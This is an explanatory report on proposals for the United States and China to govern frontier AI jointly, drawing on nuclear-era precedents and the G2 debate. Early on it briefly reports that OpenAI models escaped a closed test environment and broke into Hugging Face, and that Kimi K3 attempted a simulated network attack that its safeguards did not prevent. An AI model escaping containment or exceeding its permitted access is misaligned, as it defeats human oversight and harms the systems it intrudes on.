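# Proposals for the United States and China to govern advanced AI jointly

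## What would it mean for the United States and China to govern AI jointly?

The United States and China produce nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Scholars, research groups and former statesmen have proposed that the two countries manage its dangers together. Some want little more than regular talks and an emergency line between the capitals. Others want both governments to limit their own AI companies, and a few want a joint regime that would also bind every other country. All of these proposals can be called "US–China cooperation on AI", but they would require very different things of the two countries and of everyone else.

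### What the two would be governing

Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some concern future superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every task. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.

The proposals address two main dangers. One is misuse, which is deliberate harm that people do with AI, for example in cyberattacks or with biological weapons. In the summer of 2026, the British and American government testing bodies tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, could attack a simulated company network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A human expert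 would need roughly 20 hours for the same attack. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and weakly protected targets.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but milder incident, in which OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fought off the intrusion, so people could still correct what had gone wrong.

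Almost every plan also uses the terms "compute" and "verification". Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Verification is how each party checks that the other keeps an agreement. The two are linked because large data centres, being physical and expensive, are harder for a government to hide than computer code.

### Condominium and its neighbours

In international law, a condominium is joint sovereignty by two or more states over one territory. Britain and France ruled the New Hebrides, a Pacific archipelago that is now Vanuatu, as a condominium from 1906 to 1980. Each power kept its own police and courts, and a Joint Court sat alongside them. The islanders were citizens of neither country, and for most of the period they had no vote on how the two governed them.

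In its looser political sense, the word means joint management by two powers of a matter that also affects others. Nobody proposes to put territory under shared American and Chinese sovereignty. The legal sense is still relevant because others could end up in the position of the islanders, who lived under rules that two outside governments had settled between themselves.

A condominium is easy to confuse with a directorate, which is a small group of great powers that decides for other countries without their consent. A condominium of the United States and China would become a directorate once it issued rules to other countries. It need not do so, because two powers can also manage a common danger by restraining only themselves.

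A concert is regular consultation among several great powers under shared rules of restraint, as in Europe after 1815. Elrod (1976) studied the European Concert up to 1854 and judged it a conscious and reasonably successful attempt at a peaceful system. *Coral Bell and the Concert of Power* describes it as unusual because the powers treated each other with exceptional good faith and restraint and shared the aim of keeping a general balance of power. A condominium can work with much less goodwill, since two governments that deeply distrust each other might still set one up out of fear.

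The term G2, or "Group of Two", refers to the idea of the United States and China jointly leading on world problems in general. It describes a status without specifying what the two would do with it. Arms control is narrower and consists of agreed limits or exchanges between rivals that reduce the risk or the damage of conflict. In ordinary bilateral arms control, each side restrains its own forces, and other states are affected but take on no duties.

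### Hedley Bull on what great powers do

*The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of the international relations scholar Hedley Bull's book *The Anarchical Society* (1977), gives the standard account of such arrangements. Bull argues that a great power must have both military strength and other states' recognition that it has special rights and duties.

Bull holds that great powers contribute to international order in two ways. They manage their relations with one another by preserving the general balance of power, avoiding and controlling crises, and limiting wars. They also use their dominance over other states, whether by acting alone in their own neighbourhoods, agreeing with rivals on spheres of influence, or joining them in a concert or condominium.

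Bull's word "exploit" is less of an accusation than it sounds, because he thought inequality among states could simplify world politics. A few strong governments can settle questions that equals would dispute without end. But enough other states must accept the great powers' special role, so Bull thought the great powers do better not to spell out their privileges in full. A written charter giving Washington and Beijing authority over the world's AI would go against that advice.

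An essay published on E-International Relations criticizes the theory's two-part formula as confused, because "management" among the great powers themselves is hard to distinguish from other practices. The criticism has some merit, since Bull also treats the balance of power as a separate institution. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a reassessment forty years on, keeps the more modest point that great powers can both sustain order and undermine it.

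The formula is still useful for AI, even if its boundaries are not always clear. An emergency line for AI accidents is crisis control between two powers. A rule that no third country may train a model above a certain size is an exercise of preponderance, even if it is meant to improve safety.

### Why these two countries

The case for singling out the United States and China begins with their share of the world's AI compute. In the most quoted estimate, the United States has about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These figures appear in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan published at Oxford for other countries to pool their resources. The estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, and Goujon and colleagues date it to April 2025.

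Newer counts put China's share of AI compute lower. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

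The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese firms bought openly would bring their share to roughly 8%, close to the customs figure. So about a tenth is a better working estimate for China than 15%. It may still be low, since the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that data on Chinese computing systems cover only verified sites and give a lower bound.

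The gap in hardware is also growing. In 2022 and 2023 American firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms, and Goujon and colleagues estimate a ratio of ten to one for 2025. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The United States leads China by a wide margin in compute, but its lead in models is smaller. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US testing body CAISI found a similar gap for a newer model in spring 2026, as the title of Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* indicates.

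But in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

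The government testers found otherwise on harder tasks. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a set of 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

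In October, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, that a newer Kimi model ranked fourth on a leading general index, three points below the best American model, and that a DeepSeek model ranked second on cybersecurity. American companies released new models in November. By the end of that month, concern had shifted to China falling behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months. The reasons given include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

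China looks closer to the United States when the gap is measured as a percentage difference in scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%. A small gap in average score can coexist with a lag of many months on the hardest tasks, which is where dangerous capabilities tend to lie. Most of this evidence is consistent with a lag of four to nine months, and a shorter one for everyday work.

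That lag matters more for joint governance than who is ahead, because neither country can remove the danger by itself. If the United States alone held back its companies, it would lose its lead within a year and gain little safety, and if China alone did so, American development would continue as before.

No third country is in a comparable position. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in a database of notable models. By the count that Goujon and colleagues use, the United States released 45 notable models in 2025 and China released 31, while no other country released ten or more. Abecassis and colleagues argue that other states must therefore either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind.

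Still, there are reasons not to treat the world's AI as the property of two governments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no government can recall them afterwards. Neither government can easily speak for its own industry. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China, all of which Beijing would have to hold to any deal.

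### Three questions to put to every proposal

The labels above overlap, and authors use them loosely, so it is more useful to compare plans by whether they bind only the two powers or third states too, who else has a vote, and who enforces them. The answers roughly order the possible arrangements from least to most demanding.

| Arrangement | Whom does it bind? | Who else has a vote? | Who enforces it? |
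|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline or regular talks | The two, and only to answer | Nobody, and nobody needs one | Nobody |
| Exchange of warnings and test results | The two governments | Nobody, and nobody needs one | Each side, by ending the exchange |
| Mutual limits on models or compute | The two, and through them their companies | Nobody, though others feel the effects | Each side polices its own firms, checks the other and can withdraw |
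| Joint denial of chips or models to others | Third states, in practice | Nobody, unless the two consult | The two, through export controls and trade pressure |
| Joint rule over everyone's AI | All states | Only those whom the two admit | The two, through sanctions and perhaps force |

The table's major dividing line is between mutual limits and joint denial. The arrangements above it are arms control or something weaker, and the two powers need no one else's permission to adopt them. Below it, they begin to act as a directorate over other countries. Under treaty law, an agreement does not bind a state that has not consented to it, so Washington and Beijing would have to persuade countries such as India and France to sign, or pressure them.

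Giving other states a vote changes the kind of plan it is, even if the rules stay the same. Suppose the United States and China draft a limit on the size of training runs. If other states can amend the text before they join, the result is a multilateral treaty with two strong sponsors. If they must accept it as written or lose their supply of chips, the result is the kind of condominium, or joint rule by two powers, that should worry them.

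Some of the tools for enforcement already exist, and the United States uses them alone. Goujon and colleagues describe how an American export-control order shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 model for all users within days of its launch. Washington has also made trade deals conditional on the partner's alignment with its chip controls. Bull would have recognised this as preponderance exercised alone. China can also exert pressure through its hold over critical raw materials. A joint regime would therefore need few new tools, but the two governments, which now mostly use the existing ones against each other, would have to agree to use them on third states.

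A plan can also move down the table after the United States and China have signed it. Once they cap their own models, they will start to watch whoever is catching up. The European Union has about 5% of world compute, so the pressure from competitors would be weak at first. It would grow with each year that the caps held, and both governments would then have a reason to extend the limits to countries that never agreed to them.

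## How did earlier great powers manage common dangers together?

Great powers have tried to manage common dangers together since at least 1815, and the closest precedents for AI come from the nuclear age. Most of these attempts achieved less than their sponsors wanted. The main exception is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted largely between themselves and which nearly every country eventually joined.

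### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to keep the peace in Europe, and they admitted France in 1818. They all wanted to prevent another general war, but they disagreed about how far that entitled them to interfere in other countries. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to suppress revolutions abroad. Britain refused to support the claim, but Austrian troops overthrew a constitutional government in Naples the next year.

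The settlement over Belgium was probably the Concert's best result. When the Belgians rose against Dutch rule in 1830, the five powers met in London, recognised Belgian independence and made the new state permanently neutral. The Dutch king invaded in 1831, and a French army drove his troops back. He accepted a settlement only in 1839, and the Belgians had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg they had held for most of the decade. The powers avoided a war among themselves by fixing the borders of two smaller countries, neither of which liked the terms. Elrod's favourable judgement of the Concert extends only to 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea.

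### Stimson, Baruch and the Soviet refusal

In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly about controlling the atomic bomb. He wanted to settle matters with the Soviets before bringing in other countries, because he doubted that Moscow would take seriously a proposal from a large group of nations, many of them small. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) describe his aim as a great-power "condominium" with Moscow and London to stop the bomb from spreading. Their own model for US–Chinese talks on AI, however, is the arms control that the superpowers practised later.

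President Truman went through the United Nations instead. A committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, produced a plan in March 1946. It proposed that an international authority own or control the mines and plants that a country could use to make a bomb. The advisers thought that inspectors could not police national programmes, because the same plants served peaceful and military purposes. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, the discovery of a national one would prove a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

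Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could veto it. The United States would give up its own bombs only in stages, as the controls took effect. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

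Each country's position was reasonable from its own point of view. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check on the Soviets. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Kissinger and Allison blame the failure on sovereignty, arguing that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a rival might use against it. But the dispute over who should move first would have been hard to settle even if both governments had been willing to give up some sovereignty.

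### The test ban and China's bomb

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and in October 1962 they came close to war over Cuba. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but left the three countries free to develop new weapons. More than a hundred countries signed within months. China refused, calling the treaty a fraud that protected the three countries' nuclear monopoly, and France also refused. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

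President Kennedy also hoped to use the treaty against China, which was close to building a bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstructed his efforts from declassified American documents. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the talks with the Soviets was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. Averell Harriman, his ambassador-at-large, then suggested a trade. Because the Soviets feared a nuclear-armed Germany, the two powers could agree to restrain both Germany and China, and could threaten to destroy the Chinese facilities if necessary.

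The US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff studied ways of coercing China, from propaganda to a small nuclear weapon. They thought it unrealistic for the United States to use open force, but that China might give in quickly instead of escalating if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

Soviet leaders were not interested in cooperating against China's nuclear programme. When Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject in May 1963, the Soviet ambassador complained about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would have given West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. Kennedy considered giving up the fleet as part of a deal, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it. In July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese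 programme himself or accept American action.

Khrushchev answered that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. He also would not isolate Beijing while France was refusing the test ban. Burr and Richelson add that he could hardly have discussed action against a fellow communist state, however bad Soviet relations with China were.

Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant an air strike when he wrote of "action". His interest was serious, since at the end of July the Pentagon asked for a plan to attack the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. But he never ordered an attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used enriched uranium, so the United States had considered attacking a programme it misunderstood.

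The danger also turned out to be smaller than Kennedy had feared. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia or make Beijing reckless. China then kept a small arsenal for decades, which fits his forecast.

### Soviet offers of joint action

Six years later the United States and the Soviet Union had switched roles. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities, and the official gave him no encouragement.

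In July 1970 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union act together to prevent any "provocative" attack planned by a third nuclear power, and retaliate together if the attack took place. Semenov named no country, but Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, understood the offer as an alliance against China, with which Nixon was trying to open relations. The Americans turned it down. In 1971 the two powers signed a much narrower agreement to notify each other of nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches.

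In 1972 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev tried again, proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. NATO's defence depended on the American threat to answer a conventional Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons, and the proposal would have removed that threat. Kissinger spent a year weakening the text, with discreet help from a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow.

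Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in June 1973. They committed to avoiding confrontations that could lead to nuclear war and to consulting urgently whenever there was a risk of such a war, including when the dispute was with a third country. A separate article preserved their existing obligations to allies.

Washington had told only a few of its allies about the negotiations. French officials complained of a superpower condominium, and China's leaders were also displeased. The agreement could do less than they feared. Four months after the agreement, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the two powers consulted each other and drafted a ceasefire together. When the fighting continued, Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops jointly and warned that he might send his own alone. The United States put its forces on alert worldwide and informed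 its allies afterwards. The two governments would probably have acted the same way in the crisis without the agreement.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

The bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, resembled the one Kennedy had considered in 1963. The United States abandoned the multilateral force, and the Soviet Union tolerated the American nuclear weapons already stationed in NATO countries. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, the breakthrough came in secret talks in the autumn of 1966 and surprised the West German government. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

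Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which countries without the bomb agreed not to build it in exchange for benefits. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both. Coercing every country would have been too great a burden for the superpowers. A purely voluntary bargain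 would have failed because a few governments wanted the bomb whatever others did, and their neighbours would then have wanted one too.

On this account, most countries comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, provided that their rivals also go without nuclear weapons. The superpowers then need to coerce only the few that would spoil the arrangement. They have to do this together, because if one disciplined its client states while the other armed its own, the first would bear the burden of enforcement and lose influence.

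Coe and Vaynman call US-Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it and acted at the expense of certain states. They date it to the 1960s. Before then, each superpower saw advantages in helping some allies work towards nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union assisted China's programme until 1959, and the United States shared some nuclear technology within NATO. But China then quarrelled openly with Moscow, and France used its new independence to challenge American leadership of NATO. Both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were hard to control.

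The United States and the Soviet Union pressed reluctant governments to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity and withheld help from countries that wanted weapons. The evidence comes from archives and a data set of how the two superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or broke it. The best-known case of their cooperation dates from 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The United States confirmed this and joined other Western governments in pressing South Africa, which called off the test. South Africa still secretly built six bombs, which it later dismantled.

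The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes part of this argument in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He thinks unruly allies mattered less than the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which forced both governments to stabilise their rivalry. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, not China. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

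Nuti objects to the thesis's account of why the collusion began. He does not doubt that the two governments colluded once they had agreed on the treaty's first article, so that part of the thesis is fairly secure.

Their collusion was less consistent than the model suggests. Moscow refrained from criticising India's nuclear test in 1974, partly because India could help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help. Both governments enforced the treaty when they had no more urgent priorities, and they often tolerated a great deal from potential nuclear powers in useful locations.

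### How outsiders received the treaty

West Germany had the most to lose among the countries that eventually signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954 but still hoped for a share in a NATO or European nuclear force. According to a 1966 American estimate published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, West Germany could produce enough material for a bomb within two years.

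In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger accused the superpowers of "atomic complicity". In the same speech, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Nuclear Treaty* (1967), he complained that Washington was telling his government too little about the talks. His finance minister, Franz Josef Strauß, opposed the treaty and described it as "imposed on us" in Strauß (1967), *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*. He also called it a "super-Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled much of Europe's future without most of the countries concerned.

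The US State Department's head of intelligence analysed these complaints in a secret memorandum, Hughes (1967), *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Many critics objected on economic grounds, fearing that West Germany would lose the civilian benefits of nuclear research and that inspectors from communist countries would spy on its industry. Hughes thought the deeper reasons were political. West Germans feared a deal behind their backs and permanent inferiority to Britain and France. Wilhelm Grewe, their ambassador to NATO, said the treaty would "institutionalize inequality". Some critics also predicted that the superpowers would find more and more in common and that NATO would fall apart.

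A background paper for President Johnson's visit to Germany, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), offers another explanation. It attributes the trouble to an unspoken reluctance in Germany to permanently give up all access to nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union still blocked reunification. The two explanations are compatible, since a country that feared its interests would be traded away had good reason to keep something to bargain with.

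Kiesinger was milder in private than in public. The US Embassy Bonn's *Vice President's Visit III* (1967) records that in April 1967 he told the US vice president the treaty was a serious problem but not an unacceptable one. Hughes expected Kiesinger's government to sign in the end, but it never did, because Strauß threatened to break up the governing coalition. The Wilson Center quotes an American diplomat who could not find one supporter of the treaty among the 50 or 60 most senior politicians and officials in Bonn.

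Willy Brandt signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, soon after becoming chancellor, as part of a wider effort to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. West Germany ratified it in 1975. NATO survived, but American pressure alone had not been enough, and the United States had to wait for a German government that had its own reasons to sign.

France and China objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the superpowers' arsenals untouched. China denounced it as a plot to preserve a nuclear monopoly. France declined to sign but promised to behave as if it had. Neither lost much by staying outside, since both already had nuclear weapons, and both joined in 1992.

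India had a stronger grievance against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which classed China as a legitimate nuclear power and India as a country that must never become one. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had the bomb two years later. Indian diplomats argued that a fair treaty would restrain existing arsenals as well as new ones. India refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974. In Maddux and Macdonald, Nuti reports that India's criticism had irritated Moscow mainly because it might encourage the West Germans.

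### What won most countries over

The United States and the Soviet Union made concessions to get the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted. Members without nuclear weapons gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty would last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. Any member could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

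Several changes directly addressed German concerns. The United States offered to let Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, carry out inspections during a transition period, which eased the fear of communist spies. It also interpreted the treaty as allowing a future united Europe to inherit British or French weapons. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* lists further German suggestions that Washington wrote into the draft. Both superpowers also used rewards and threats to press their clients to join, so the treaty's near-universal membership was never wholly voluntary.

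In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Kissinger and Allison counted nine in 2023: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They also counted 186 countries that had pledged not to build nuclear weapons. Together with the five recognised powers, these make up the treaty's 191 members, if North Korea is still included despite announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

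It is uncertain how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because many of its members never wanted a bomb. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, while earlier studies had found little effect. The superpowers' pressure on their own allies supports Coe and Vaynman's conclusion. In the 1970s, the United States made South Korea and Taiwan stop work on nuclear weapons, though both had the industry to continue.

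Much of the treaty's success came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) notes that members extended it indefinitely in 1995 and that 187 countries attended the review conference five years later. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the Cold War had made it easier for countries outside the treaty to evade pressure, and that American dominance afterward greatly strengthened the campaign against proliferation. If they are right, two cooperating superpowers can start such a regime, but their rivalry limits how well they can enforce it.

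In "The Great Irresponsibles?" (1980), Hedley Bull gave the United States and the Soviet Union some credit for managing their rivalry during the previous two decades. But he thought that both had since abandoned the restraint expected of great powers, and that neither had done enough to meet poorer countries' demands for a fairer order. He was writing just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the US Senate had set aside the second SALT treaty, so he saw their cooperation near its lowest point. His complaint about poorer countries has held up better, since the nuclear powers still have not disarmed.

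### When co-management worked, and how AI differs

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little about nuclear weapons until each could destroy the other. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, they could not even agree on who should act first. AI has not yet given the United States or China the power to destroy the other. The American lead in compute also gives Washington reason to hope it can win outright, much as it hoped to keep its nuclear lead in the late 1940s.

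In the Cold War, both governments owned the weapons they were limiting. Kissinger and Allison point out that private companies develop AI, and that nuclear weapons were physical objects that each side could count. Large data centres can be counted too, but a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. He favours a détente built on AI arms control, partly because he expects the companies to behave better if the governments compete less. The nuclear cases are no test of this, because no private firm was racing to build its own bomb.

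The NPT also depended on offering other countries useful technology without the dangerous part. A country could have power reactors and still forgo the bomb, though civilian and military uses were never completely separate. The separation is much weaker with frontier AI, because a model that helps a company write software may also find flaws in other people's software. The nearest equivalent would be to sell other countries access to models that stay on American or Chinese computers. Those countries would then depend on the two powers for a technology used across their economies, a far larger sacrifice than West Germany made over reactors.

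Most countries accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they feared a nuclear-armed neighbour more than they wanted a bomb. Few governments now fear a neighbour's AI model in the same way. Many are more afraid of falling behind, and they would take little comfort from a promise that their neighbours will fall behind too. Coe and Vaynman think the group of potential spoilers must stay small, but with AI it could therefore be large.

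Control over supplies made enforcement easier. After India's nuclear test, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries began to coordinate their nuclear exports. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that fewer countries can build a bomb when suppliers form a cartel, and that competition among great powers makes cartels harder to maintain. The supply of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated as the nuclear market was. But the United States and China are competing to equip the rest of the world, and Chinese companies give many of their models away. Even in the nuclear field, the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* finds that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is weakening the system that earlier cooperation supported.

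Finally, the nuclear powers had time to negotiate. The non-proliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968, seven years after a UN resolution called for one, and France and China did not join until 1992. Chinese AI models trail American ones by months. Limits on AI that took seven years to negotiate would cover models that nobody used any more, so the two governments would need to agree on how to revise the limits quickly before they agreed on the limits themselves.

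## Why did the G2 idea fail after 2009, and has it returned?

The G2 idea failed within about two years of becoming widely known. Two prominent Americans promoted it, but China's premier rejected it twice in 2009. By the end of 2010 the two countries were quarrelling over Taiwan, Tibet, North Korea and the seas around China. President Trump revived the name in 2025. Chinese officials still avoid the name, although they now accept some of what it implied.

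### What Bergsten and Brzezinski wanted

C. Fred Bergsten, a former US Treasury official who directed the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, had proposed a G2 since 2004. His best-known version, "A Partnership of Equals", appeared in the journal Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2008 and started from a complaint about China's conduct. In passages reproduced in China Economics Blog's *BERGSTEN on China's trade challenge* (2008), he accuses China of all but guaranteeing the failure of the Doha Round, the world trade talks of the time, by refusing to open its markets further. He admits that American and European farm protection also did damage, but he is especially worried by China's regional trade deals, which he expects to produce an Asian bloc that would divide the world economy into three.

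Bergsten proposed offering China a share in running the system it was undermining. His main recommendation was that the United States make China its "main partner in managing the world economy", as quoted in a hostile commentary on the website of the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project in Washington. Its author objected that this put an authoritarian government ahead of America's democratic allies and of India. Bergsten thought it would be politically unwise for the two governments to use the term G2 in public.

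Bergsten (2012) later described the arrangement more fully to a US Senate subcommittee in *Assessing the Strategic and Economic Dialogue*. He listed exchange rates, the trade regime and climate change as problems on which nobody could make progress unless Washington and Beijing agreed. He considered the G20, the group of the largest economies, too big to work well, and said the European Union seldom took a single position. The two governments would therefore settle their positions first and take them to the existing institutions, where other countries would still have a say.

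Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had been President Carter's national security adviser and had negotiated the opening of full diplomatic relations with China in 1978, wanted something much broader. In January 2009 he gave a speech in Beijing for the 30th anniversary of those relations, which China Daily printed, *Moving toward a reconciliation of civilizations* (Brzezinski, 2009). He wanted China to join the talks with Iran and help resolve the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The two countries might also mediate informally between India and Pakistan, and they would discuss a standby UN peacekeeping force for failed states and the global abolition of nuclear weapons. To promote all this he called for "an informal G2", with the two presidents meeting regularly to talk about the world in general. His Financial Times article that month, "The Group of Two that could change the world", ended in almost the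 same words as the speech.

Bergsten's plan would have restrained and coordinated the two powers themselves. Parts of Brzezinski's plan dealt with other countries' conflicts, which is closer to a directorate, although he also wanted to expand the G8 group of industrial countries to 14 or 16 members.

The 2008 financial crisis made both versions look plausible. The United States was the world's largest debtor and China its largest creditor. China sold far more to Americans than it bought from them, and lent much of the proceeds back by buying US government debt. Washington needed the lending to continue, while Beijing feared that the Americans would print money and reduce the value of its savings. In March 2009 the president of the World Bank, Robert Zoellick, and its chief economist, Justin Yifu Lin, published an article titled "Recovery Rides on the 'G-2'". Scissors cites their article in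 *A U.S.-China G-2*, a sceptical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, but argues that the partnership was already weakening. The two countries depended on each other financially, which gave them good reason to cooperate on the recovery but much less reason to cooperate on Iran or the Middle East.

### How the idea collapsed

In the spring of 2009 Elizabeth Economy and Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, attacked the proposal in "The G-2 Mirage", also in Foreign Affairs. They argued that the United States and China still disagreed about how the world should work, and that a grander partnership would raise expectations neither could meet and the disappointment would worsen their disputes. Radio Free Asia's *U.S.-China G-2 Plan Sparks Debate* summarises their examples, including Sudan, where China bought oil and the United States wanted pressure over human rights. Economy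 and Segal also doubted that Beijing could overcome resistance inside China to keep its promises on product safety and the environment. They wanted Washington to coordinate its China policy with Japan, the European Union and other allies instead.

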